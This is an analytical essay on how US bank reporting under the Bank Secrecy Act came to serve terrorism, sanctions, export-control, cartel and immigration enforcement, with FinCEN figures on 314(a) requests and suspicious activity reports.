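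Banks were no better placed to recognise terrorist fundraising. The Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that the government designated a terrorist supporter in 2002, reported sending $3.7 million overseas in 2000. Much of its money went to places like Bosnia, Chechnya and Afghanistan. A bank would see a charity sending money to people in war zones, and at least some of the money probably did go to them. In January 2002, FinCEN tried to describe the warning signs, using five cases from real suspicious activity reports. The cases contained ordinary signs of money laundering, plus customers from countries that FinCEN associated with terrorism.

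A bank that has to look for terrorists, but has no useful way to recognise them, may fall back on religion or nationality. Roth and colleagues considered this unfair and useless, because almost none of a bank's Muslim or Arab customers have anything to do with terrorism. They did see some value in making banks look, because it forces terrorists to raise money in secret, which is riskier and costs more. They thought this deterrent effect was significant, although nobody could measure it.

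They were much more hopeful about what banks could do once the government had a name. By August 2001 the government had reason to believe that two al Qaeda operatives, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, were in the country. Both had accounts at small New Jersey banks and used them until the day before the attacks, sometimes to pay for hotel rooms. On August 27 al Hazmi used his debit card to buy tickets on American Airlines Flight 77 for himself and his brother. Hani Hanjour, who flew that plane into the Pentagon, had opened an account at the same bank at the same time and given the same address. If the FBI had known where the two men banked, it could have found them, and might then have connected all five hijackers on the flight.

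At the time, however, an agent would have had to guess which of several thousand banks to ask and then wait for paper copies. The recently retired founder of the FBI's terrorist financing section told the Commission's staff that under the new arrangements the Bureau would find al Mihdhar "in a heartbeat".

This example is the monograph's best argument for financial surveillance of terrorists, but it hardly supports suspicious activity reports. Agents would have found the hotel rooms, tickets and shared address in the banks' own account records. A search of the government's database would have found no suspicious activity report on either man. The example supports subpoenas, identity checks and the 314(a) request.

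### Counting the 314(a) requests

One agent told the Commission's staff about a terrorism case in which ordinary methods had turned up two bank accounts. A 314(a) request, which makes thousands of firms search their records for a named suspect, then turned up 19 more. If any part of the system has been good at tracing terrorists, it is probably this one.

FinCEN's *Industry Partnership Results in Valuable Investigative Leads*, a press release about the programme's first months, gives the earliest count. Later totals come from FinCEN fact sheets, including one published in October 2012, and the most recent from the quarterly notices in ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). Subtracting each row from the next gives the last column below.

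| Counted up to | Terrorism requests | All requests | Terrorism share of the total | Share since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2003 | 64 | 188 | 34% | – |
| August 16, 2005 | 155 | 424 | 37% | 39% |
| October 16, 2012 | 395 | 1,778 | 22% | 18% |
| October 1, 2024 | 834 | 7,190 | 12% | 8% |
| September 30, 2025 | 889 | 8,219 | 11% | 5% |
| January 6, 2026 | 905 | 8,469 | 11% | 6% |
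| June 23, 2026 | 940 | 9,091 | 10% | 6% |

The last two columns differ because the running total includes the early years, when terrorism accounted for more than a third of requests. For example, according to ABA Banking Journal, the running total at the start of the year that ended in September 2025 was 834 terrorism requests out of 7,190, or 11.6%. Over that year, investigators made another 1,029 requests, of which 55, or 5.3%, concerned terrorism. The running total rose to 889 out of 8,219, and terrorism's share of it fell by less than one percentage point, to 10.8%.

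FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, which covers the same twelve months, reports 58 terrorism requests out of 1,065. The counts differ slightly, perhaps because of when FinCEN logs a request, but the share is again about 5%.

Terrorism investigators still use the tool. They made about 34 requests a year between the 2005 and 2012 counts, about 37 a year over the next twelve years, and 55 in the year after that. Over the same periods, money laundering requests rose from roughly 155 a year to 415 and then to almost 1,000. Terrorism's share of requests fell because people investigating other crimes found the searches so useful.

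FinCEN helped them do so. Ten federal agencies sent requests in 2003. In 2010 FinCEN opened the system to certain agencies outside the federal government, including foreign ones, according to its statement supporting the rule (FinCEN, 2025). In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies submitted the names of 6,883 people and firms and received 64,259 matches.

FinCEN may also have relaxed its conditions for laundering cases. According to its 2005 and 2012 fact sheets, investigators had to show that a laundering case was significant and certify that they had exhausted traditional methods. Even under those conditions, approved cases included cigarette smuggling and investment fraud. The September 2025 fact sheet mentions neither condition. The only requirement it lists is to certify that there is credible evidence, which also applies to terrorism cases. FinCEN could still be applying the old conditions without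 publishing them.

Even the 5% may overstate how much investigators use the system against groups like al Qaeda. In 2025 an executive order directed the government to treat drug cartels as terrorist organisations. Some of the recent terrorism requests may therefore be searches for drug money, but FinCEN doesn't publish how many concern cartels.

It is harder to establish how much the requests achieve. By August 2005, agencies had told FinCEN of 77 arrests and ten convictions, without separating terrorism cases from money laundering cases. By 2012, FinCEN had received feedback on only 43% of requests. Of the requests covered by replies on its newest form, 74% had contributed to an arrest or indictment. The rate for all requests is probably lower, because agents have less reason to fill in the form when a request didn't help them.

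### Twenty-six million reports a year

The number of reports keeps growing. According to FinCEN, firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2025. Officials searched the database more than 63.9 million times.

Of the searches in that last figure, people at 464 agencies ran about 2.5 million with FinCEN's own search tool. The other 61.4 million came from a few federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems. FinCEN doesn't explain how those systems count a search, but software that checks long lists of names could run millions of searches without anyone looking at a screen. The total is therefore better evidence of how thoroughly agencies have built the reports into their work than of how often an investigator learned something.

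FinCEN also published FBI figures on how many of the FBI's active investigations are linked to a suspicious activity report or a currency transaction report.

| FBI programme | Active investigations linked to reports | People under investigation named in suspicious activity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Organised crime and drugs | 47.6% | 1,353 |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% | 5,257 |
| Transnational organised crime, foreign terrorist organisations | 32.8% | 581 |
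| Public corruption | 27.4% | 848 |
| International terrorism | 15.1% | 279 |

International terrorism comes last. The 279 people in that row appeared in 636 suspicious activity reports, about one in every 7,500 that firms filed that year. The third row presumably consists largely of cartels and similar groups now labeled as terrorists, and its rate is more than twice as high, so reports designed for drug money seem to work better on terrorists who sell drugs.

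The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also uses the reports heavily. According to its *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), its criminal investigators searched the reports in 94% of their cases, and the main subject had at least one report on file in 88.6% of the investigations they opened. Tax crimes made up 53.3% of cases in one chart, which appears to cover all cases with a report on file, and 66.3% in another, which appears to cover cases that began with a report. Narcotics accounted for 2.5% in the paper's breakdown of crimes. According to the IRS's annual report, its criminal investigators spent nearly 64% of their time on tax crimes and 11% on narcotics.

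A tax agency is expected to investigate tax, but these figures also fit what Senator Proxmire and Congressman Patman originally wanted from the Bank Secrecy Act, which was to catch tax evaders. Later purposes added new groups of users without replacing the earlier ones, and all of them now search the same database.

### What a link can't prove

In fiscal 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" bank reports and obtained convictions of 2,795. These figures do not show that the reports led to the arrests.

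Suppose an informant tells the FBI that a restaurant owner is bribing a health inspector. The restaurant takes in a lot of cash, so its bank has filed currency transaction reports for years. The FBI opens a case, searches the owner's name and finds the reports. The investigation is now linked to them, although they didn't prompt it and may add nothing to it. To judge what such a link shows, we would need to know how many restaurant owners who are not under investigation also have reports on file. The FBI and IRS figures don't include that comparison.

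The same problem affects the IRS's 98% conviction rate in cases where the main subject had a report on file. Prosecutors pick cases they expect to win, and the IRS gives no rate for cases without reports. Its agents search the reports in 94% of cases, which leaves few cases without a search for comparison, and those are probably unusual in other ways.

A better figure is the share of IRS investigations that began with a report, which was 11.7%. Nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. Agents might have reached some of the same people by another route, but this figure comes closer to measuring the reports' effect than anything else the two agencies have published.

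The gap between 15.1% and 47.6% in the FBI table does not prove that reports are a third as useful against terrorists. Drug trafficking produces cash, which triggers reports whether or not they help an investigation. A terrorism investigation may begin with a tip about a student who has $900 in the bank and has never done anything a bank would report. In such a case, a single report could matter more than fifty in a drug case. Some successes may also be secret. Roth and colleagues, who had access to classified files, wrote that FBI financial tracking had helped prevent attacks in a foreign country on several occasions, though this seems to have relied on quick access to bank records rather than the reports.

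FinCEN also surveys its users. About 1,400 responded in fiscal 2025, and 91% of those who query the data found it valuable. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what can be learned from the survey. People who rarely find anything in the database are also less likely to respond.

### Does it matter that nobody reads most of them?

Critics of the system think it produces far too many reports. Sources for the FinCEN Files, a 2020 investigation based on leaked reports, told BuzzFeed News that officials never read most suspicious activity reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted roughly 167 million cash reports over ten years and found that law enforcement had looked at a small percentage of them. If the Treasury had raised the $10,000 threshold with inflation since 1972, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and firms would have filed at least 90% fewer reports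 in every year since 2014. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* describes the same dispute a few years earlier, when some in the industry and in Congress argued that the reports did little to catch launderers, while law enforcement agencies opposed any cut.

The agencies reply that nobody can know in advance which report will matter. A report supplies an address, an account number or the name of a business partner, and once investigators have a suspect, they can use these details to reconstruct the network around that person. William Fox, who ran FinCEN in 2003, similarly defended 314(a) requests as a way to bring "disparate bits of information" together quickly.

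This is a fair answer to the complaint about unread reports, because a form may give an agent an address she needs years after it was filed. But the same argument would justify a report on every payment anyone makes. To defend the present threshold, the agencies would have to show how much the reports on smaller transactions add, and whether a subpoena or a 314(a) request would have found the same information.

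The agencies now mostly defend the reports as an archive to consult after someone else has supplied a name. This is a large concession, because in 2001 people hoped the reports would reveal unknown terrorists. The archive is equally useful whatever the person is suspected of, which helps explain why it has attracted so many users who don't work on terrorism or drugs.

### Fraud, by way of laundering

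Section 314(b) protects banks from lawsuits when they share information with each other, and terrorism has also become a tiny part of that sharing. By FinCEN's count, more than 65,480 suspicious activity reports mentioned section 314(b) in fiscal 2025, and a little over 80 of those, about one in 800, concerned terrorism.

On June 12, 2026, FinCEN issued guidance that the protection also covers suspected fraud. *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that mail fraud, wire fraud and bank fraud are among the "specified unlawful activities", the crimes whose proceeds it is illegal to launder. So a bank that suspects fraud may share what it knows to help combat laundering, even if it hasn't identified any proceeds being laundered.

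If a customer adds a new payee and sends it $40,000 a few minutes later, FinCEN's guidance lets the customer's bank alert the receiving bank immediately and share the IP address used to log in or footage from a branch camera. There are good reasons to want banks to share this information. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* cites $15.9 billion in losses that consumers reported in 2025, and notes that a scammer with an account at one bank often has victims at another. Many banks had held back from sharing because they weren't sure the law would protect them.

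The same reasoning also applies beyond fraud. Most crimes committed for money have proceeds, and the list of specified unlawful activities is long. When the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced the guidance, it told banks that they could also share information about "other specified unlawful activities." A provision that Congress wrote for terrorism and laundering therefore covers a large part of the criminal law.

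People disagree about how new the guidance is. Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator now in private practice, told American Banker that it largely matched FinCEN's earlier view. He also said that the statute protects sharing information about money laundering and terrorist financing, but not about fraud itself, and that no court has tested the protection. Banks must still register with FinCEN before they take part, and they cannot show each other suspicious activity reports. They may use what they receive only against money laundering, which FinCEN now interprets to include the fraud behind it.

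FinCEN did all of this in a fact sheet. Congress did not amend the statute and the Treasury did not change its regulations, so a later administration could narrow or widen the guidance by issuing another fact sheet. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the guidance and asked Congress to put the protection into law.

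## How did sanctions and export controls come to rely on bank reports?

Sanctions are government bans on dealing with particular people, firms or countries, and for decades they had little to do with the Bank Secrecy Act. Most of them rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. President Carter first used it in November 1979 to freeze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the sanctions and publishes a list of the people and firms they cover.

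Sanctions stop the money of people whom officials have already identified. In principle, the bank simply compares its customers, and the names on their payments, with OFAC's list. If a name matches, the bank generally freezes the money and has ten business days to tell OFAC. It doesn't have to judge whether the customer's behaviour looks odd, as it does for a suspicious activity report. Such a report may tell officials about someone they have never heard of, and the bank can often let the payment go through and report it afterwards.

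The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 was part of the legal basis for the Treasury's cash reports before 1970, and it was also the main sanctions law until Congress limited it to wartime in 1977. After that, sanctions and bank reports had separate statutes and were supposed to serve different purposes. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering: An Inquiry into a Disciplinary Transnational Legal Order*, note that governments often combine sanctions with anti-money-laundering rules but still administer sanctions through separate processes.

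### Drug traffickers as a foreign emergency

The United States used sanctions against criminals before it used bank reports for foreign policy. In October 1995 President Clinton declared that drug traffickers centred in Colombia were an extraordinary threat to American security, and froze the property of four leaders of the Cali cartel. OFAC could then add their relatives, front companies and business partners to the sanctions list without charging any of them with an offence. The Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act of 1999 extended the method to major traffickers anywhere in the world and made it permanent, so the president no longer had to declare an emergency.

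Clinton had also used emergency powers in 1995 against groups that attacked the Middle East peace process. President Bush extended those powers to terrorism worldwide in Executive Order 13224, signed on September 23, 2001. The order initially listed 27 names and let the Treasury add anyone who helped those listed or was "otherwise associated" with them.

By then, a bank might have to deal with the same trafficker or terrorist under both systems. In December 2004 FinCEN removed some of the duplication. It told banks that a report to OFAC of frozen property belonging to a listed terrorist or drug trafficker would also count as a suspicious activity report, and that OFAC would pass it to FinCEN. A bank had to file separately only if it knew something suspicious beyond the match to the sanctions list. That year the Treasury also brought OFAC and FinCEN together in a new Office of Terrorism and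 Financial Intelligence, headed by an under secretary. The office also used the Treasury's access to records of the international payment network SWIFT.

OFAC could use bank reports to find companies linked to a name on its sanctions list. When OFAC added a name, banks had a reason to search their past records and report more.

### Banco Delta Asia

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury cut a foreign bank off from American banks, is an anti-money-laundering measure, but its best-known use was against North Korea.

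On September 15, 2005, the Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in Macau, as a primary money laundering concern. It accused the bank of serving North Korean agencies and front companies for over twenty years and accepting their counterfeit dollars, and it linked some of these clients to drug trafficking. The Treasury also proposed to ban American banks from keeping accounts for Banco Delta Asia, but the ban required a regulation, so American banks did not yet have to do anything.

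Depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days, before the regulation took effect, and the Macau government put its own administrators in charge. The United States had not frozen any deposits itself, but the Macau authorities froze about $25 million in some fifty accounts with North Korean connections. Banks elsewhere in Asia also began closing North Korean accounts, since any of them could be next to lose access to dollars.

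American diplomats were negotiating with North Korea over its nuclear weapons that same week. The Treasury maintained that the bank was a law enforcement matter unrelated to the talks, but North Korea refused to continue them until it got its money back. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The negotiators reached a deal in February 2007. In March, the Treasury issued the final rule against the bank, and five days later it said the North Koreans could have all $25 million. North Korea promised to spend the money on humanitarian and educational purposes.

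Then no commercial bank, including the Bank of China, would move the money, which the Treasury had spent eighteen months describing as illicit. In June 2007, the money finally went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank to a North Korean account at a bank in the Russian Far East. The Treasury did not repeal its rule against Banco Delta Asia until August 2020.

This small action worked very well as financial pressure. Its effect on counterfeiting and drugs is much less clear, since the North Koreans recovered all their money, including deposits that officials had connected with crime. Prosecutors sometimes bargain over seized money, but they don't usually return all of it to restart arms control talks. Whatever the Treasury intended in 2005, by 2007 the American government was using a laundering finding as leverage in those talks.

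### One bank, two sets of violations

In December 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.92 billion in a settlement with the American authorities. The deferred prosecution agreement covered breaches of both the Bank Secrecy Act and the sanctions laws, which shows how closely the two systems had become linked inside a bank.

The first part concerned Mexico. HSBC's American bank had failed to properly monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from its Mexican affiliate, and had bought more than $9.4 billion in U.S. cash from it. The Sinaloa cartel and a Colombian cartel laundered at least $881 million through HSBC. According to the Justice Department, traffickers in Mexico sometimes deposited cash in boxes made to fit the tellers' windows. Congress had overhauled the Act in the 1980s for cases like this.

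The other part concerned sanctions. From the 1990s until 2006, HSBC affiliates sent about $660 million in forbidden payments through the United States for customers in Iran, Cuba, Sudan, Libya and Burma. Staff left out the names of sanctioned countries or banks so that American filters would not stop the payments. The traffickers and the Iranian banks had different aims, but in both cases the bank hadn't properly established who was behind a payment. Many large banks now have a single financial crime department check for both money laundering and sanctions violations.

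BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in 2014, which HSBC had not done. It paid $8.97 billion, more than four times as much as HSBC, for processing over $8.8 billion in payments for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. The case involved no drug money. The governor of France's central bank said the transactions had broken no French or European rule. American law applied because they had passed through New York.

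Penalties on this scale affect what banks report. A bank can lose billions for missing a sanctioned client, while a needless report takes some staff time and federal law protects the bank from being sued by the customer. The pressure has not eased, and FinCEN's *Press Releases* from autumn 2026 include a $1.2 billion penalty against Bank of America for failing to mitigate and report "priority national security risks". FinCEN used this security language even though the violations fell under a law about bank records.

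### The step towards chips

Export controls are rules about which goods, software and technology may leave the United States, who may receive them and for what use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It has licence applications and shipping records, but a smuggler can lie on a customs form. BIS had much less information about who paid for the goods.

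Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 prompted FinCEN and BIS to issue an alert that June, which BIS later described as their first joint alert. It asked banks to watch for companies evading the export controls on Russia and Belarus, and to include the key term "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" in any suspicious activity report on the subject so that investigators could find all such reports with a single search. The agencies issued a second alert on Russia in May 2023.

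On November 6, 2023, FinCEN and BIS issued a joint notice that extended the request to the rest of the world under the key term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT". The notice lists thirteen red flags. Several concern the buyer, such as a company with little web presence, a customer who won't say who will use the goods, a supposedly civilian buyer whose address is a military facility, or an item that doesn't fit the purchaser's line of business. Others concern the payment, such as a price far above the market rate or a last-minute change to the country the payment comes from. Another is a mail centre or logistics firm named as the final recipient on the shipping documents. The agencies warned that no single flag proves anything and that banks should consider all the circumstances.

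None of this required a new law or a change to Treasury regulations. FinCEN reminded banks in the notice that their existing duty to report already covered the use of a bank to help commit crimes, "including sanctions or export control evasion". Congress had amended the purpose clause in 2001 to let intelligence analysts use the reports, but in 2022 FinCEN could add a new subject with a few pages of guidance.

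Banks file these reports as usual, but the compliance officer also puts the key term in the narrative and in a field for notes to FinCEN. The agencies also want details of the goods, the shipping companies and the owners of the firms involved. BIS finds the reports by searching for the key term and compares them with its own enforcement records. If the evidence supports a suspicion, BIS can open an investigation, stop a shipment or propose a foreign company for the Entity List. Companies on this list can't receive specified American goods without a licence, which BIS often refuses.

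### What BIS got out of it

FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* (2023) describes the first year of reports on Russia. Between June 28, 2022 and July 12, 2023, banks and other firms filed 333 reports with the Russian key term, covering almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. That is about one in 14,000 of the suspicious activity reports filed in a year. The dollar total is imprecise because it includes attempted or uncompleted transactions and reports that amend or continue earlier ones.

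One report concerned an American maker of parts for moving fluids. It received wire transfers from Russia from December 2021 until October 2022, after which a company in Central Asia began paying for purchases instead. The change of customer suggested that a middleman had taken over, though each payment might have looked harmless on its own. Another American company, which makes underwater technology, returned money to a Russian "ecological center". The money had come from the Hong Kong subsidiary of a Chinese firm that was on the Entity List for helping Russia monitor submarines.

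The programme was aimed at the Russian army, but of the 1,795 people and companies that its 333 reports put in the database, 976 had addresses in the United States. Another 322 had addresses in Russia, 130 in China and 126 in Hong Kong. Many of the Americans were presumably sellers who did not know where their goods would end up.

According to FinCEN, the reports started some investigations and strengthened others, and led BIS to detain and seize exports. Export Compliance Daily's *US Shares Export Control Evasion Trends Identified by Banks, Investigating Leads* (2023) quotes Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, as saying that BIS had already used some of the reports to add companies to the Entity List. A year later, Axelrod said BIS had been able to "action" about 13% of the reports it had reviewed, meaning that they had contributed to leads, investigations, Entity List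 proposals or other enforcement (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

Thirteen per cent is respectable for a system in which officials never look at most reports. But a report that adds one address to an existing file may count as "actioned", so the figure doesn't show how many shipments BIS stopped that it would otherwise have missed. Axelrod was also speaking to banks whose help he wanted. He asked them to put a summary at the top of each report, which suggests that BIS staff were having trouble getting through them.

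### Can a bank see an AI chip?

The November 2023 notice lists the kinds of technology that deserve banks' scrutiny, starting with advanced semiconductors, including "artificial intelligence (AI) chips", and supercomputing hardware, including the graphics processors on which companies train AI models. Quantum technology, hypersonics, military bioscience and aerospace follow. FinCEN's announcement of the notice also includes advanced semiconductors among the technologies that a joint strike force of BIS and the Justice Department prioritizes.

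However, this is one line in a long list. FinCEN has published alerts and notices on mail theft, timeshare fraud and human trafficking at the World Cup, but its list of them, which runs to June 2026, includes none specifically on AI chips. FinCEN also issues non-public advisories, so banks may have received something more detailed.

Banks have difficulty recognising a chip sale from the payment. If a trading company in Malaysia wires $4 million to a server dealer in California, the dealer's bank sees two company names, two banks, an amount and perhaps a few words such as "computer equipment". It could find out that the buyer is six months old and has no website. But unless it finances the sale, for example through a letter of credit, it probably won't see the contract, the chip model or the certificate naming the end user. In most of the reports on Russia, the transaction details didn't specify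 the exact item, and the banks inferred the type of goods from the companies' lines of business.

The bank might therefore report a legal sale of office servers and miss a shipment of controlled chips ordered by a well-established distributor, because, unlike the dealer, it doesn't know what was sold and can only notice that a buyer is unusual. Even so, its reports already give the government some information about who is acquiring large amounts of compute, through a money laundering law.

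BIS has continued to tighten the rules that banks are supposed to help enforce. *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes the agency's latest controls, from November 2026. Several of the 2023 red flags describe this kind of diversion through a third country.

Such requests also burden companies that have done nothing wrong. Money Laundering News (2023), a law firm's blog, concluded from the November notice that many customers in international trade should now face some extra checks. A small exporter of machine parts may have to explain its buyers to the bank just because it sells abroad.

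### Special measures without the wait

Under Section 311, the Treasury could ban accounts only by regulation, which took eighteen months in Banco Delta Asia's case. Congress has since passed two laws that let the Treasury act faster against particular kinds of target. FinCEN lists all three together as its special-measure powers.

| Law | What the Treasury must find | How it can cut the target off | Examples |
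|---|---|---|---|
| Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act (2001) | A primary money laundering concern | By regulation | Banco Delta Asia, Macau (2005–2007); Huione Group, Cambodia (2025) |
| Section 9714 of the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act (2021) | The same, in connection with Russian illicit finance | An order is enough | Bitzlato, a cryptocurrency exchange (2023) |
| FEND Off Fentanyl Act (2024) | The same, in connection with illicit opioid trafficking | An order is enough | CIBanco, Intercam and Vector, Mexico (2025) |

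Under the two newer laws, the Treasury can also ban transfers of funds to or from the target, even if the target has no account at an American bank. It first used the fentanyl law on June 25, 2025, against two Mexican banks and a brokerage, which it accused of laundering money for cartels. Mexican regulators took over the management of all three within days, before the American orders came into force. Depositors and regulators in Macau had also reacted to the announcement alone.

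Formally, these laws still depend on a finding about money laundering. But one concerns a foreign government's sphere of influence and another concerns a drug, so Congress has begun to write special measures for whatever problem is most urgent. The fentanyl law also directs the powers at the drug trade again, after two decades in which the Treasury used them for many other purposes.

### The campaign against Iran

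The Treasury's current campaign against Iran combines almost every tool in this history. President Trump ordered "maximum pressure" on Iran in February 2025, and FinCEN started a series of meetings with banks and law enforcement to support it. A larger effort, Operation Economic Outcast, began on August 24, 2026 at the president's direction, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Highlights Post on Iran-Focused Operation Economic Outcast* (2026).

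Newsroom America lists FinCEN's contributions during the first weeks. On September 10 it invited whistleblowers to report Iran-related breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act and sanctions for a possible reward. On September 16 it briefed global banks. On October 1 the Treasury acted against the A7 Network, a payment network with ties to Russia that Iran was using to evade sanctions. OFAC sanctioned the network, while FinCEN proposed a special measure, a rule against transfers involving its agents, and issued an alert to help banks spot and report its transactions. FinCEN later issued an order cutting off MEXC Global, a cryptocurrency exchange.

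Two weeks after the A7 action, FinCEN asked banks to report signs that Iran was diverting *khums*, a religious payment that Shi'a Muslims make. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Iraqi Bank and Iranian Offshore Lenders* (2026) lists as one red flag a charity that solicits donations but doesn't seem to provide any charitable services. That would be suspicious in a charity of any faith. A bank with many Shi'a customers still has to separate the payments that reach the Iranian government from the far larger number that presumably don't. The New York banks failed to solve the same problem when they tried to write a profile of terrorist financing after 2001.

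On November 23 the Treasury sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and people that it said were moving Iran's money. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front Companies* (2026) lists the three executive orders behind the action. One covers parts of Iran's economy, including finance, and another covers its metals industry. The third is Executive Order 13224, which Bush signed twelve days after September 11.

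On the same day, FinCEN published an analysis of financial activity potentially linked to what it calls Iranian shadow banking, the use of exchange houses and front companies to evade sanctions. *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026) reports that the activity took place between January 2025 and August 2026, and *Nearly $15 billion in possible Iranian 'shadow banking' flagged by US Treasury* (Hilotin, 2026) puts the total at $14.7 billion. FinCEN bases its trend analyses on bank reports, so this figure presumably comes from them. It measures activity that looked suspicious, not how much of the money belonged to Iran or how much the sanctions have stopped.

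Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the designations began with a bank's report. But the agencies have arranged the work in a loop. FinCEN tells banks what to look for, banks report it, analysts map the networks, and OFAC lists the companies. The names of those companies then go back to the banks.

### The same task under another name?

Axelrod argued for continuity, telling a webinar run by Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks, that "when an item goes overseas, there is a financial transaction that accompanies that." A bank looking for a chip smuggler checks much the same things as a bank looking for a cartel's accountant, such as who owns the company, whether its business makes sense and why the money goes through a third country. The targets also overlap, as they did at HSBC.

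The legal argument is just as strong because deliberately evading sanctions or export controls is a federal crime, and the 2020 purpose clause also mentions national security. Halliday and colleagues recount a similar expansion in international standards, which the Financial Action Task Force extended from drug money to terrorism and later to the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

Bankers, though, experienced it as a different job. Axelrod opened a talk at a financial crime conference in June 2024 by asking the audience why he was there. Brasseur (2024), who covered the event for *Compliance Week*, wrote that many in the room probably didn't know BIS or its work. They may just have been unfamiliar with a new duty, in which case the problem would fade with time.

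A more serious difference is that BIS and OFAC can act against a company on suspicion, without a trial. They can put it on a list, often on evidence it never sees. The company can ask to come off the list or sue, but by then its banks have usually dropped it. In a drug case, prosecutors may eventually have to prove a reported suspicion in court, and someone will normally check the report before anyone is punished. A mistaken report can therefore do more damage in sanctions and export control cases than in a criminal investigation.

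Sanctions also differ from policing in their aims. Police want to catch particular offenders. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury would not relent "until the Iranian regime's coffers are empty" (quoted in Newsroom America, *Treasury's Operation Economic Outcast Targets Iran's Shadow Banking Networks, Iraqi Bank*, 2026). This is a goal of economic warfare. One may support it, but it would be odd to call it crime control, even if each company on the list has broken the law.

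The continuity argument is convincing about methods. It explains why banks can look for export-control evasion with the staff and software they already have, and why FinCEN needed only an alert to begin. It doesn't show that the purpose is the same. The statute is broad enough to cover the new use, as it was with drug money, but using a law for investigating crimes to put pressure on foreign governments is a larger change than extending it from one crime to another.

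Two alerts about violence in the West Bank are the clearest evidence that what banks are asked to find suspicious depends on American policy. On February 1, 2024, President Biden authorised sanctions on people involved in the violence, and on the same day FinCEN asked banks to report payments connected with Israeli settlers' attacks on Palestinians. It issued a supplementary alert in July. President Trump revoked the sanctions order on January 20, 2025, and FinCEN withdrew both alerts nine days later, although the violence was no more legal than it had been a year earlier. The reports banks had already filed presumably stayed in the database.

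## How did bank reports come to serve immigration enforcement and investigations of political groups?

On January 20, 2025, the day he revoked the West Bank sanctions, President Trump signed Executive Order 14157, on naming drug cartels as terrorist organisations, and Executive Order 14159, on enforcing the immigration laws against everyone in the country illegally. Neither order changed the Bank Secrecy Act, but over the next eighteen months FinCEN issued a series of alerts and orders that focused bank reporting on cartels and illegal immigration. In September 2025 a presidential memorandum added political violence as a third subject.

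### Cartels as terrorists

In February 2025 the State Department designated eight groups as Foreign Terrorist Organizations. Six were Mexican cartels, including those of Sinaloa and Jalisco, and the other two were the gangs Tren de Aragua and MS-13.

The terrorist designation added to the good reasons banks already had to avoid these groups' money. Laundering had been a crime since 1986, and the Treasury had been putting traffickers on its sanctions list since 1995. Now anyone who knowingly provides money or services to a designated organisation commits the crime of supporting terrorism, even if they only wanted a fee for moving cash. The designation also opened the reports to more readers, because Congress had let intelligence agencies use them against terrorism. That purpose did not obviously include studying a drug cartel's finances before, but now it does. Investigators can also certify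 a 314(a) request about a cartel as a terrorism case, though this matters less, since money laundering was always a sufficient ground.

The powers that Congress added to the system after September 11 thus became available for use against the drug trade, the original target of much of the system. FinCEN's first alert of 2025 concerned cartels smuggling banknotes from the United States into Mexico, a subject that was already familiar to the President's Commission on Organized Crime in 1984. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *FinCEN Warns US Financial Institutions of Bulk Cash Smuggling Risks*, described the alert as one of several signs that officials would concentrate on cartel money. FinCEN later issued alerts on oil smuggling and Chinese money laundering networks.

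FinCEN also used geographic targeting orders, temporary orders that require firms in one area to keep extra records or file extra reports. Congress created this power in its 1988 drug law. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses (firms such as Western Union that transfer money or cash cheques) in parts of California and Texas to file currency transaction reports on amounts well below the usual $10,000. In September it issued a new version that added parts of Arizona. Court orders have excused firms in the Southern District of California and some in Texas from complying, as FinCEN (2025) acknowledged in a footnote to a later alert.

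### Wages sent home

In that later alert, issued on November 28, 2025, FinCEN urged money services businesses to look for and report cross-border transfers involving "illegal aliens", its term for people without legal status in the United States.

These firms must already report a transaction of at least $2,000 if they suspect it is relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation. FinCEN stated that this includes sending abroad "funds derived from unlawful employment", and asked firms to mark such reports with the key term "FIN-2025-Alert003". Working without permission is not a federal crime for the worker, though using someone else's Social Security number to get the job is. The reporting rule applies either way, because it covers violations of any law.

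Reason's *The Trump Admin Wants Western Union and MoneyGram To Report on Immigrants* (2025) objected that FinCEN was using USA PATRIOT Act powers to find under-the-table work. The objection to this new purpose is fair, but the power to require suspicious activity reports predates that act. It comes from the 1992 law, which Congress passed mainly because of drug money.

A firm would probably struggle to follow the alert accurately. Suppose a roofer hands a clerk $2,200 in cash to send to his mother in Honduras. The clerk sees a name, an identity document and an amount. None of these shows whether the roofer has a work permit, and the alert lists no red flags to help. FinCEN conceded that the vast majority of remittances, which came to more than $72 billion in 2024, are legitimate. Banks had much the same problem with terrorist financing after 2001. A clerk who still wants to comply may judge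 customers by their accent or nationality.

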